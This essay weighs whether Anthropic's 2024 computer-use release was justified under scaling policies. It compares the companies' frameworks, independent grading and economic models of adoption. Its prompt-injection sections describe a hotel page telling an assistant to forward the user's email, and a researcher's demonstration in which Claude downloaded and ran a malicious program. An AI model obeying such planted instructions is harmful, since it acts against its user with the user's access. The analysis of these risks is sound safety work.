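# Is it justified to release capable AI features before scaling policies require higher security?

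## What scaling policies require before a release

A scaling policy is an AI developer's published set of rules for which protections its models must have, depending on their dangerous abilities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes such policies as commitments that developers make in advance and that take effect when a model crosses a stated threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have written their own. The practice began as voluntary, but since January 2026 California has required every large developer to publish and follow such a policy, and New York passed a similar act in December 2025.

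The dispute over early release goes back to October 2024, when Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic argued that it was better to release the feature while its models still needed only the lower of its safety levels, so that problems could come to light before more dangerous models had it. To judge that argument, readers need to know some of the rules behind it, especially what changes when a model reaches the higher level and who decides that it has.

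In scaling policies, "security" nearly always means weight security, which is the protection of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. When people ask whether a feature like computer use is secure, they usually want to know whether an outsider could hijack it or a customer could use it to cause harm. A developer can be good at one kind of security and bad at the other, because guarding a data centre well does not protect a user whose AI assistant reads a malicious web page.

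### The if-then commitment

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required certain protections to be in place by the time a model reached a given level of dangerous ability (Anthropic, 2023). If the protections were not ready, Anthropic promised to pause the scaling of its models or delay their release. The promise covered only catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

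Anthropic modelled the scheme loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered set of protections. ASL-1 covers systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess, and requires no protections. ASL-2 was the level for Claude 2 and its contemporaries, which showed early signs of dangerous ability but were too unreliable to be of practical use to, for example, someone building a biological weapon. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed a low level of autonomous ability. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any model that needed ASL-3. The company acknowledged that the biosafety analogy is weakest here, because the highest biosafety levels deal with existing pathogens, while the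 higher ASLs deal with systems that nobody had built.

The version in force when computer use came out was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), or version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October of that year. It separates the trigger from the response. A capability threshold is the ability that sets off stronger protection, and the "required safeguards" are the protections that go with it. Version 2.0 has two thresholds:

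- **Weapons.** The model can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic tests this by comparing what such people could do in up to a year with full access to the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023. A model over this threshold needs ASL-3 protection of both kinds, against misuse and against theft.
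- **AI research.** The model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or can dramatically speed up AI progress. A model over this threshold needs at least ASL-3 protection against theft.

Anthropic quantified "dramatically". It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computation behind leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training contributed a factor of about 3. Together, these multiply to roughly 35 times a year. Two years of such progress in a single year (35², which Anthropic rounds to 1,000 times) would cross the threshold.

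Version 2.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic put them on a list of abilities to keep investigating, partly because the same skills might help defenders. The lack of a threshold matters for a feature that operates a computer, since hacking is one of its more obvious uses.

Version 2.0 also makes more allowance for what competitors do. In 2023, Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models as part of the background risk, to avoid a "race to the bottom". A footnote added in 2024 allows Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protection and so creates a serious risk for the world. The reasoning is that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

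### Deployment safeguards and weight security

Each ASL has two parts, one of which is a deployment standard that covers the model's use by Anthropic's employees and customers. At ASL-2 this standard consists of a published description of the model, an enforced usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, and a reward for anyone who reports a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past all kinds of refusals). At ASL-3 Anthropic must also show that its safeguards hold up against persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous ability in question. Expert testers have to find that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help, and the company has to be able to detect and fix a breach quickly. In the plans it published that October, Anthropic described four layers of safeguards: controls on who has access,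 misuse classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring by other models, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks.

The security standard protects the model's weights. At ASL-2 it should stop most opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3 it should also stop most attempts by activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state-sponsored programmes that attack many targets. It need not stop a state that specifically targets Anthropic, or the ten or so non-state groups with comparable means. Anthropic left these attackers out because further testing should confirm that the model would add little to the harm they can already do. It expected the standard to occupy 5 to 10 per cent of its staff.

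This is less than Anthropic had promised a year earlier, when ASL-3 security was also supposed to prevent states from stealing models without significant expense. In May 2025 the company narrowed the standard again, this time in its coverage of insiders.

Several policies draw on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND that Anthropic cites as guidance. RAND defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should withstand. Level 1 should withstand amateurs, level 2 professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the standard operations of the world's most capable hacking institutions, which in practice means leading states, and level 5 should withstand those institutions' top-priority operations. ASL-2 security reads much like RAND's level 2 and ASL-3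 much like level 3, although version 2.0 does not equate them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly and gives a reason for each choice.

Scaling policies require weight security once a developer possesses a dangerous model, because a thief can steal it before release, and deployment safeguards when people start to use it. Holding back a release therefore does not reduce the need for weight security, and releasing a feature through a company's own servers does not in itself give anyone the weights.

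### The release procedure in version 2.0

Anthropic first makes a preliminary assessment of whether a model, new or existing, is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through full testing. A model meets this standard if it shows a fourfold gain in "effective compute" or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for drawing more ability out of a model have accumulated. Effective compute expresses an improvement as the increase in training computation that would have produced it. Anthropic's own growth figures for computation and algorithms (4.2 × 2.8, or about 12 times a year) imply a fourfold gain every six to seven months, so the two criteria are met at about the same rate. A model that meets neither needs no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decides otherwise.

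The first version had set the interval between rounds of testing at three months. Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal. It argued that the longer interval would give its teams time for better tests. That may well be right, but a model can also gain abilities for longer before new tests are required.

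A model that meets either trigger gets a comprehensive assessment, in which Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available techniques. Anthropic maps the ways someone could do catastrophic harm with the model and tests for the skills this would require. It tests versions of the model without safety training, since a jailbreak or theft could undo that training, and gives its testers the resources a realistic attacker would have. It also informally forecasts how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. The assessment should ideally take about a month.

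Staff then compile the findings in a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the model is far enough below the thresholds. Before deploying it, they must share the decision and the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If Anthropic cannot show that the model is safely below a threshold, it must treat the model as having crossed that threshold, even if no test has shown that it did.

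In that event, the same two officers use a second report to decide whether the ASL-3 safeguards meet the standard. Anthropic must also check that the model does not need ASL-4, although in October 2024 it had not yet written that level's thresholds.

If the protections are missing, Anthropic may use interim measures that give the same assurance but are quicker to set up, such as blocking certain answers, switching to a weaker model for certain subjects, or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no interim measure is good enough, it must withdraw the model from use or, where the problem is theft, delete the weights. It expected to do either only rarely. Until ASL-3 security is in place, it may not train any model as capable as the one that needs it. A lack of ASL-3 deployment safeguards does not stop training in the same way.

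### Where a new feature fits in

These requirements all apply to models. A new feature on an existing model has no separate procedure and matters only through what it adds to the model's abilities. "Agent scaffolding", the software that lets a model take many steps towards a goal, counts towards the six-month trigger, and the comprehensive assessment has to allow for tools that an attacker might attach. The Responsible Scaling Officer can also order an assessment on their own judgment. A feature that helped a model complete software tasks of two to eight hours unaided would also count, because Anthropic treats that ability as an early checkpoint for the AI research threshold.

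The procedure does not cover harm that a feature can do without bringing anyone closer to a weapon or to automated research. The main example is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, and so makes the model act against its user's wishes. The capability thresholds do not mention prompt injection, and neither do the ASL-2 and ASL-3 deployment standards, which are written for cases where the user is the attacker rather than the victim. Anthropic deals with harms short of catastrophe through its usage policy and other work outside the RSP.

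The first version came a little closer to a rule for features. At ASL-3, it required intensive expert testing of "each deployed modality", meaning each way of offering the model, such as a programming interface or a fine-tuning service. But this testing covered only catastrophic risks.

A company can therefore release computer use on an ASL-2 model without violating its scaling policy, and its compliance is not evidence that the feature is hard to hijack.

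### The rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, which has two levels. A model at High, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains them, could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a model at Critical could open up new ones. Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels", which cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Here are the rules of all three companies side by side, with Anthropic's as they stood in October 2024:

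| Policy | What triggers protection | When it is due | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 2.0 (October 2024) | A model reaches a capability threshold, or Anthropic cannot rule it out | Weight security: on reaching the threshold, and before training any model as capable. Deployment safeguards: before internal or outside use | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | A model reaches High or Critical | High: before deployment. Critical: during development too | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group |
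| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | A model reaches a critical capability level | Before general release; for AI research abilities, also before large-scale internal use | A corporate governance body that the framework does not name |

Anthropic has since replaced its text with one centred on regular risk reports. That rewrite came earlier in 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed in July. OpenAI was still using version 2 of its framework in the autumn of 2026. It announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, used the existing levels to designate the company's first Critical model.

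The table simplifies OpenAI's High level. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, the requirements for a model at High depend on the type of risk. For biological and chemical risks, the model needs security controls and, if outsiders will use it, safeguards against misuse. For cyber risks, it probably also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. For AI self-improvement, it needs only security controls. According to the same commentary, OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical.

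The companies' rules differ most for the period between training and release. Anthropic's deployment standard covers use by its own staff. OpenAI's rule for High mostly concerns release to outsiders, so the company can use a High model internally for some time under lighter conditions. By November 2026, OpenAI was describing protections for every stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse once a model is public.

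### How independent graders score the policies

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, have done the most detailed grading of these documents. They scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria each, giving quotations and reasons for every score. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A score of 0 per cent means that a framework does not mention the matter, and 100 per cent means that it meets the highest possible standard. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

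The scores are low. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, for version 2.2 of its policy, and OpenAI second with 33. Google DeepMind got 20, the median was 18, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54. Stelling and colleagues take this to mean that much better policies are feasible now.

These scores compare young policies with those of industries that have decades of practice, so 34 per cent does not mean that Anthropic takes a third of the precautions it should. The graders give credit for a written commitment whether or not it is well designed, and they could not check whether companies keep their commitments. They note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing the evaluation results it had promised. SaferAI also discloses that it helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati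 company that came third. The ranking depends on the method too. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, while AI Lab Watch, a rival assessment that also looks at what companies do outside their frameworks, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

The scores on individual criteria are more useful than the totals. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for having a defined way of deciding whether to go ahead with a model, which is among the frameworks' stronger areas. The frameworks are much weaker on the standards for making that decision. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable targets for its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Most thresholds use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Four companies, including Anthropic, shared the top score of 50 per cent for commitments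 to stop development when protections fall short. Anthropic lost marks for promising only to "act promptly" to reduce the risk when a deployed model lacks its safeguards.

This vagueness means that companies must use judgment to decide when a model has crossed a threshold, and therefore whether they can release a feature before the stricter rules apply. Under all three policies, the company that wants to make the release also makes that judgment. Anthropic's rule that it must treat a doubtful model as a dangerous one does limit its discretion, but Anthropic's own officers decide which models are doubtful.

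## Computer use in October 2024: the case for releasing early

On 22 October 2024, a week after version 2.0 of its scaling policy took effect, Anthropic released computer use to outside developers. The feature ran on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), Anthropic called computer use an experimental "public beta" and said it was releasing the feature early to get feedback from developers.

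Despite the label, this was a general release. Any developer could use the feature that day through Anthropic's API or Amazon's and Google's cloud services. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, an entry in the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index, lists no checks on who the customers were. Six companies, including Canva, DoorDash and Replit, had already begun trying the feature on tasks that took dozens or even hundreds of steps.

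### How computer use worked

Anthropic did not supply the computer. Its documentation for developers, *Computer use (beta)*, sets out a loop between Claude and a program that the developer runs:

1. The developer sends Claude a task, such as saving a picture of a cat to the desktop, along with a list of the tools it may use.
2. Claude replies with a request for an action, such as taking a screenshot or clicking at a certain point.
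3. The developer's program carries out the action and sends back the result, often a new screenshot.
4. Claude requests another action, and the loop goes on until it replies with ordinary text instead.

Claude's tools were a mouse and keyboard with screenshots, a text editor, and a command line. To click a button, Claude had to work out how many pixels across and down to move the cursor, and Anthropic trained it specifically to do this. The training used only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, with no internet access. Anthropic's researchers were surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

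The results were still poor. On OSWorld, a test of realistic tasks in desktop and web applications, Claude completed 14.9 per cent of tasks from screenshots alone. That was nearly twice the score of the next-best system, but people usually manage 70 to 75 per cent. Giving Claude 50 steps per task instead of 15 raised its score to 22 per cent. According to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, published with the release, Claude completed about half of the operating-system tasks but only about one in thirteen of the office-software tasks.

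Claude saw the screen as a series of still pictures, so it could miss a brief notification, and it could not yet drag or zoom. While Anthropic's staff were filming their demonstrations, it accidentally stopped one of the recordings and lost the footage. In another demonstration, it stopped working on a coding task and began looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

It could already do some useful work, though. Platformer's *The AI agents have arrived* recounts how Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, had it write a lesson plan on *The Great Gatsby* while he did other things, and saw no obvious errors. Casey Newton, who wrote the article, pointed out that such software would only get better. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says New AI Model Is Better at Using Computers* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Anthropic was comparing its newest model with the most skilled human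 users, though the model still lagged behind them.

### The argument in five premises

In *Developing a computer use model*, a post that accompanied the release, Anthropic said that computer use might make future models that need ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards more dangerous. Anthropic therefore judged it "likely better to introduce computer use now", on a model that needed only ASL-2, and to start work on the safety problems before the stakes rose. It made the point more strongly in a statement quoted in Windows Central's *Anthropic's upgraded Claude AI model outperforms OpenAI-o1 in coding*, saying it was "far better" to give computers to "today's more limited, relatively safer models".

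Neither statement is a full argument. Spelled out, the reasoning seems to need five premises:

1. Models will operate computers sooner or later, whatever Anthropic does now.
2. While a model needs only ASL-2 safeguards, the harm that the feature can do is limited.
3. Real use reveals safety problems that a developer would otherwise find later or not at all.
4. Developers can solve those problems before models that need ASL-3 or ASL-4 safeguards arrive.
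5. The solutions will still work on those more dangerous models.

If all five are true, releasing the feature in 2024 was safer than first adding it to a more dangerous model.

Anthropic took the first premise for granted, and the evidence for it is good. Other companies were already working on the same thing. *Claude Controls Computers*, a news item from the period, mentions that Microsoft researchers had recently released a tool to help models find buttons and windows in screenshots, and that Amazon had hired staff from Adept, a start-up that trained models to operate applications. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* reports that three months after Anthropic's release, OpenAI announced Operator, an agent that could browse the web and act there. So somebody would have released the feature. It is harder to know whether rivals would have moved as fast if Anthropic had waited.

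The second premise depends on Anthropic's finding that the upgraded model, with computer use included, stayed at ASL-2. That finding is about catastrophic risks, so it doesn't cover smaller harms such as the theft of one user's files.

The fourth and fifth premises are the most doubtful, but the argument may not need them in full. Anthropic wrote only that it could "begin grappling with" safety problems, and a head start has some value even if those problems remain unsolved when the first ASL-3 model arrives. This weaker argument supports adding computer use to an ASL-2 model, but to justify keeping it on the more dangerous models that follow, Anthropic would need either working solutions or a new argument.

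### Did the feature add new skills?

In support of the second premise, Anthropic claimed that computer use mainly lowers the barrier to a model's applying the skills it already has, and does little to increase those skills. The model card addendum goes through the three kinds of catastrophic risk that Anthropic tested for:

- **Weapons.** Operating a computer is unlikely to add much risk unless the model also has dangerous scientific knowledge, and Anthropic tests for that separately.
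- **Cyberattacks.** Computer use might let novices run attack scripts by pointing and clicking, but people who need that much help probably lack the other knowledge required for an extreme attack.
- **Autonomy.** Anthropic's early-warning tests measure software engineering, for which a model does not need to use a mouse.

Taken literally, the claim that the feature added no skill is wrong. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, pointed out that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not reliably identify where on a screenshot to click. Anthropic had trained a new ability into the model. But clicking accurately is not dangerous in itself, and Anthropic needed to show that the feature gave the model no new dangerous knowledge. Its reasoning is sound on that narrower point.

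A more serious difficulty is that Anthropic's own weapons threshold largely measures whether a model lowers barriers, since a model crosses it by significantly helping people who have only a basic technical education. A feature that makes existing skills easier to apply could therefore add as much risk as a new skill would. The reasoning about cyberattacks also depends on the model being unable to supply the knowledge a novice lacks. With a more knowledgeable model, the same feature could let a novice carry out an attack from start to finish. Anthropic limited its conclusion to "this level of capability" and promised further research as the feature improved, so its claim supports both releasing the feature in 2024 and repeating the assessment with every stronger model.

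The upgraded model did not trigger the full evaluation that the scaling policy requires for "notably more capable" models. Anthropic tested it in all three areas anyway and found it stronger than its predecessor in each, but not capable enough to require ASL-3. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes tested it jointly before release and published their technical report four weeks after the release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also assessed it independently. According to the AI Agent Index, the outside testers reported results but took no position on whether the model was safe or appropriate to release, so Anthropic made that judgment alone.

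### How prompt injection works

Anthropic discussed prompt injection at more length than any other safety problem. Suppose a user asks Claude to compare the prices of three hotels, and one hotel's web page contains an instruction for AI assistants to open the user's email and forward the latest messages to a stranger. When Claude takes a screenshot of the page to find the price, the screenshot includes the instruction. If Claude treats it as part of the task, it will forward the messages.

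CAISI, the US government's successor to its AI Safety Institute, attributes the weakness to how developers build such agents. The model generally receives its trusted instructions and outside material as one combined input, so an attacker can hide instructions in what looks like ordinary data, such as an email or a web page.

A chatbot without tools that reads the hotel's page can at worst give a bad answer, but a model that controls a computer can act on what it reads, with whatever access its user has given it. The attacker does not need an Anthropic account, so Anthropic cannot stop the attack by banning abusive customers.

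### Who took the precautions

Anthropic put most of its own effort into preventing customers from misusing the feature. Before the release, its testers found several ways to abuse computer use, including creating accounts in bulk, getting around age checks and filling in forms abusively, but they judged none of these risks imminent. Anthropic built classifiers that could detect when a customer was using the feature and whether harm was occurring. It also limited Claude's ability to create accounts or post on social media. Because a US presidential election was two weeks away, it monitored requests related to the election and steered Claude away from registering web domains and interacting with government websites.

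Against hijacking, it relied much more on developers. Its documentation advised them to:

- run Claude on a separate virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with as few privileges as possible
- keep it away from sensitive data such as passwords
- restrict it to a list of approved websites
- have a person confirm any action with real consequences, such as a payment
- tell their own users about the risks and get their consent.

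Anthropic also gave developers a demo program that ran inside a container, a sealed-off part of a computer. The company admitted in the same documentation that Claude would sometimes follow commands on a web page even when they conflicted with the user's instructions.

This division of labour had a technical basis, because the developer's program carries out every click and the developer is therefore well placed to block a dangerous one. But the precautions remove much of the feature's value, since an assistant with no access to accounts and only a few approved websites cannot book a trip or answer email. Anthropic did not require the precautions, and developers who wanted a useful product had a reason to relax them.

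Anthropic trained the upgraded model to resist prompt injection. Its model card addendum describes the attacker in this training as a malicious user who tries to override the developer's instructions. A malicious web page that harms an innocent user is a different problem. The addendum gives no figures for how often either kind of attack succeeded. In later documentation, Anthropic told developers that it had added another layer of defence.

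### The first tests and reactions

The first public demonstration of an attack came within three days. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, put a plain written request on a web page and sent Claude there. Claude downloaded a malicious program from the page and ran it, which gave an outside server control of the machine. Willison (2024), in *ZombAIs*, noted that Anthropic had warned of this possibility, but still found the ease of the attack "somewhat jarring".

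The security writer Daniel Miessler, in *UL NO. 456*, doubted that this was prompt injection. He argued that computer use is designed to follow instructions, and that Claude had done so. The name makes no difference to the user, since the model obeyed a stranger either way. But Miessler's objection shows why the problem is hard to solve. People will sometimes want Claude to follow instructions it finds on a page, for example when they ask it to install a program using the maker's guide, so a defence has to allow those instructions while blocking Rehberger's.

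Rehberger's test supports the third premise less than it seems to. Outsiders did quickly expose a serious weakness while the model was too limited to do catastrophic harm with it, but Anthropic already knew about the weakness and had described it in the documentation. The test added a public demonstration of how little skill an attacker needed, which may have been useful to developers who had skipped the warnings.

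Commentators were divided on Anthropic's reasoning. Axios' *Bots venture beyond the text box*, published two days after the launch, took it as a sign that Anthropic and OpenAI were coming to agree that the way to make AI safe was to release it quickly to developers and the public. Axios also warned that both companies would find it harder to stay focused on safety as competition grew. It expected that as computer-use agents improved, attention would turn quickly from their limitations to their potential misuse, for example in spam and cybercrime.

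The sharpest criticism came from Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival OpenAI. He faulted Anthropic for releasing its agent without proper safeguards and said that OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same. An update to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024) reports his remarks and adds that concern over prompt injection had apparently delayed OpenAI's own agent. Zaremba had a commercial interest in the comparison, but if the report of the delay is right, another leading company considered the same weakness and decided to wait, at least for a while.

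### What Anthropic left unsaid

Anthropic never said what would count as solving a problem like prompt injection. It could have published the share of attacks that succeeded in its tests and set a lower figure to reach before it put computer use on an ASL-3 model. Without a measure like this, nobody outside the company could check whether the fourth premise had come true. Setting a target would also have required Anthropic to decide how much risk is acceptable, since perfect resistance may be out of reach. Anthropic later conceded that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection.

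Anthropic also set no date. The argument assumes that safety work will finish before more dangerous models arrive, but Anthropic did not estimate when either would happen. It did not commit to withdrawing or restricting computer use if an ASL-3 model was ready first. It promised to keep evaluating and improving its safety measures, but it could keep that promise without ever having to hold the feature back.

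The post compares releasing the feature widely in 2024 with adding it later to a more dangerous model, but does not consider a restricted release in 2024. Anthropic already had several partner companies trying the feature, and it could have invited security researchers to join them. Rehberger needed only a web page and access to Claude for his test, so an invited tester could have done the same. Anthropic's best reply would be that it could not have known whom to invite. An open release brings in people with unexpected skills and purposes, who use software that none of the chosen partners have. That is plausible, but Anthropic did not make this argument or give any other reason to think it would have learned less from a few hundred selected testers.

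## When learning from an early release outweighs its risks

Developers can try out a feature with chosen testers first, so learning justifies a general release only if they would learn more from it than from such testing and the extra lessons are worth the harm the release causes.

### A condition for early release

As far as safety is concerned, early general release pays if

**(q × r − r0) × H > C + A**

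where:

- *H* is the expected harm from the feature's flaws once models at the higher safety level have the feature, if nobody has fixed the flaws by then
- *r* is the share of that harm that early public use would let the developer remove, if every lesson still applied to the stronger models
- *q* is how far the lessons do still apply, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely)
- *r0* is the share of the harm that restricted testing would remove anyway
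- *C* is the harm that the feature does in the meantime
- *A* is the harm from prompting rivals to move faster.

As an example with invented numbers, let *H* be 100, *r* 0.6, *r0* 0.2, *C* 3 and *A* 5. If half of what the developer learns carries over (*q* = 0.5), early use removes 30 per cent of the later harm and restricted testing removes 20 per cent. The difference is 10 units, which exceeds the 8 units of *C* and *A* combined, so the release does more good than harm. If *q* is 0.4, early use removes only 24 per cent, the difference falls to 4 units, and the release does more harm than good. The release breaks even when *q* is about 0.47.

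A small change in *q* therefore reverses the answer, and the developer has to guess *q* before the stronger model exists. The result is just as sensitive to *r0*. If the developer learned nothing from restricted testing, the benefits of the release in this example would outweigh its risks even with *q* at 0.14, so comparing a general release with no testing makes the release look much easier to justify than it is. The formula can also miss the advantage that a developer can run restricted tests on the dangerous model itself, shortly before general release, and doesn't need to carry lessons over from a weaker one.

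*H* partly depends on the developer's own plans. A company that would keep the feature off stronger models until it had fixed the flaws faces a small *H* and gains little safety by learning early. The case for early release is strongest if dangerous models will get the feature whether or not anyone has solved its problems. Competition makes that likely, but each company still chooses what to put on its own models.

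The condition leaves out the feature's ordinary benefits to customers. Those benefits may be a good reason to release it, but Anthropic claimed that an early release was safer, and that claim has to hold without them.

### Two economic models with opposite advice

Economists have studied a similar choice, how fast a whole economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend adopting it slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may bring a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses, with damage proportional to the technology's power. A sector that has adopted it by then may be unable to switch back to the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that find out too late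 that chatbots harm their students' learning.

A hypothetical planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses starts with an estimate of the probability of a disaster and lowers it as time passes without one. The planner moves a sector to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the current risk of a disaster, multiplied by the chance that the sector will be stuck with the technology and by the harm that would cause.

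In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive if one is coming, and half of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. A year without a disaster initially lowers the planner's estimate of that probability by only 0.8 percentage points. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, it should take almost 60. The faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay sacrifices little when the later gains are so large. For technologies whose possible damage is small compared with their output, faster improvement should instead speed up adoption.

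Adopting a technology while it is weak can be risky, because a sector that gets locked in early will still be using it when it is powerful, and will then suffer greater damage.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) often favours faster adoption. In its two-period model, a planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals that share. The planner therefore learns nothing if no one adopts AI, and learns for certain whether it is harmful if the whole economy does.

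Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 3 if it is harmful, and has a 35 per cent chance of being harmful. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Adopting AI everywhere for one period has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 3, or −0.05, so a planner who could learn nothing would leave it alone. The prospect of learning changes this:

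- If the planner can reverse the decision, full adoption loses 0.05 at first but gives a 65 per cent chance of a benefit of 1 in the second period. The total is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.65, or 0.535.
- If adoption is permanent, full adoption loses 0.05 in both periods, for a total of −0.095. The planner learns the truth but cannot act on it.
- If adoption is permanent but the planner starts with half the economy, and extends AI to the rest only if no harm appears, the total is about 0.09.

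With these benefits and damages, full reversible adoption is worthwhile up to a 49 per cent chance of harm, compared with 33 per cent if the planner cannot learn. (The formula for this limit in Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign where his own payoff equation requires a plus. The minus sign would put the limit at 90 per cent.)

The two models differ mainly over where knowledge comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the planner learns at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology. They call this a simplification, but a reasonable one, because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans calls it "lab learning" and shows how the advice changes when learning requires use:

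| How people learn about harms | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | An optimist should adopt more slowly, a mild pessimist faster |
| By testing and waiting | No change | An optimist should adopt more slowly, a pessimist should change nothing |

An optimist here is a planner who would adopt AI even with no prospect of learning more, and a pessimist is one who would not. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's work, concludes that a pause is worthwhile only if people can learn about the harms during it. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves accept that early adoption might teach society something or add to the risks, and that trying a technology in a few sectors could make sense. So the disagreement is largely about facts, which may differ from one risk to another.

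Gans expects learning in the lab to work where test conditions resemble real ones, as they do for medicines and building standards, and to work badly where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For a feature like computer use, prompt injection mostly falls into the first group, since a test as simple as Rehberger's can expose it. But a developer will struggle to find out in a lab how many customers will give Claude their passwords or approve every action without reading it.

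Precautions reduce *C*, but they can also reduce how much can be learned from a release. Customers who follow Anthropic's safety advice are better protected, but they reveal less about what happens when people ignore it. Gans finds a related effect in his model. When adoption is reversible, reducing the damage also makes learning through use less valuable, because there is less harm left to avoid.

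Both models begin with a planner who cares about everyone, but in practice companies decide when to release their own features. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt a risky technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. For the same reason, a company that applies the inequality to its own release is likely to underestimate *C* and *A*, which fall mostly on other people. It may also keep what it learns to itself. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that private laboratories are often best placed to discover a technology's harms but want to develop it further than regulators do, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs honestly.

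### Iterative deployment

OpenAI has made the broadest case for learning through use, which it calls "iterative deployment". *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that expert predictions about AI have often been wrong, which makes it hard to plan for advanced systems in the abstract. By releasing weaker versions first, OpenAI hoped to avoid the world having only "one shot to get it right". A gradual transition would also give people and governments time to understand the technology and regulate it while the stakes were fairly low.

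In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* tied this case to a view about how AI develops. It explains that if dangerous abilities arrived in a sudden leap, existing systems would be useful mainly for practice, and developers should treat them with much more caution than they seem to need. If progress is continuous, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI now holds the continuous view, which amounts to a claim that *q* is high. But it describes lessons from earlier models and other training methods as "useful but not definitive", and it expects it may have to limit some future systems to trusted users, or release only the tools an AI has developed rather than the AI itself.

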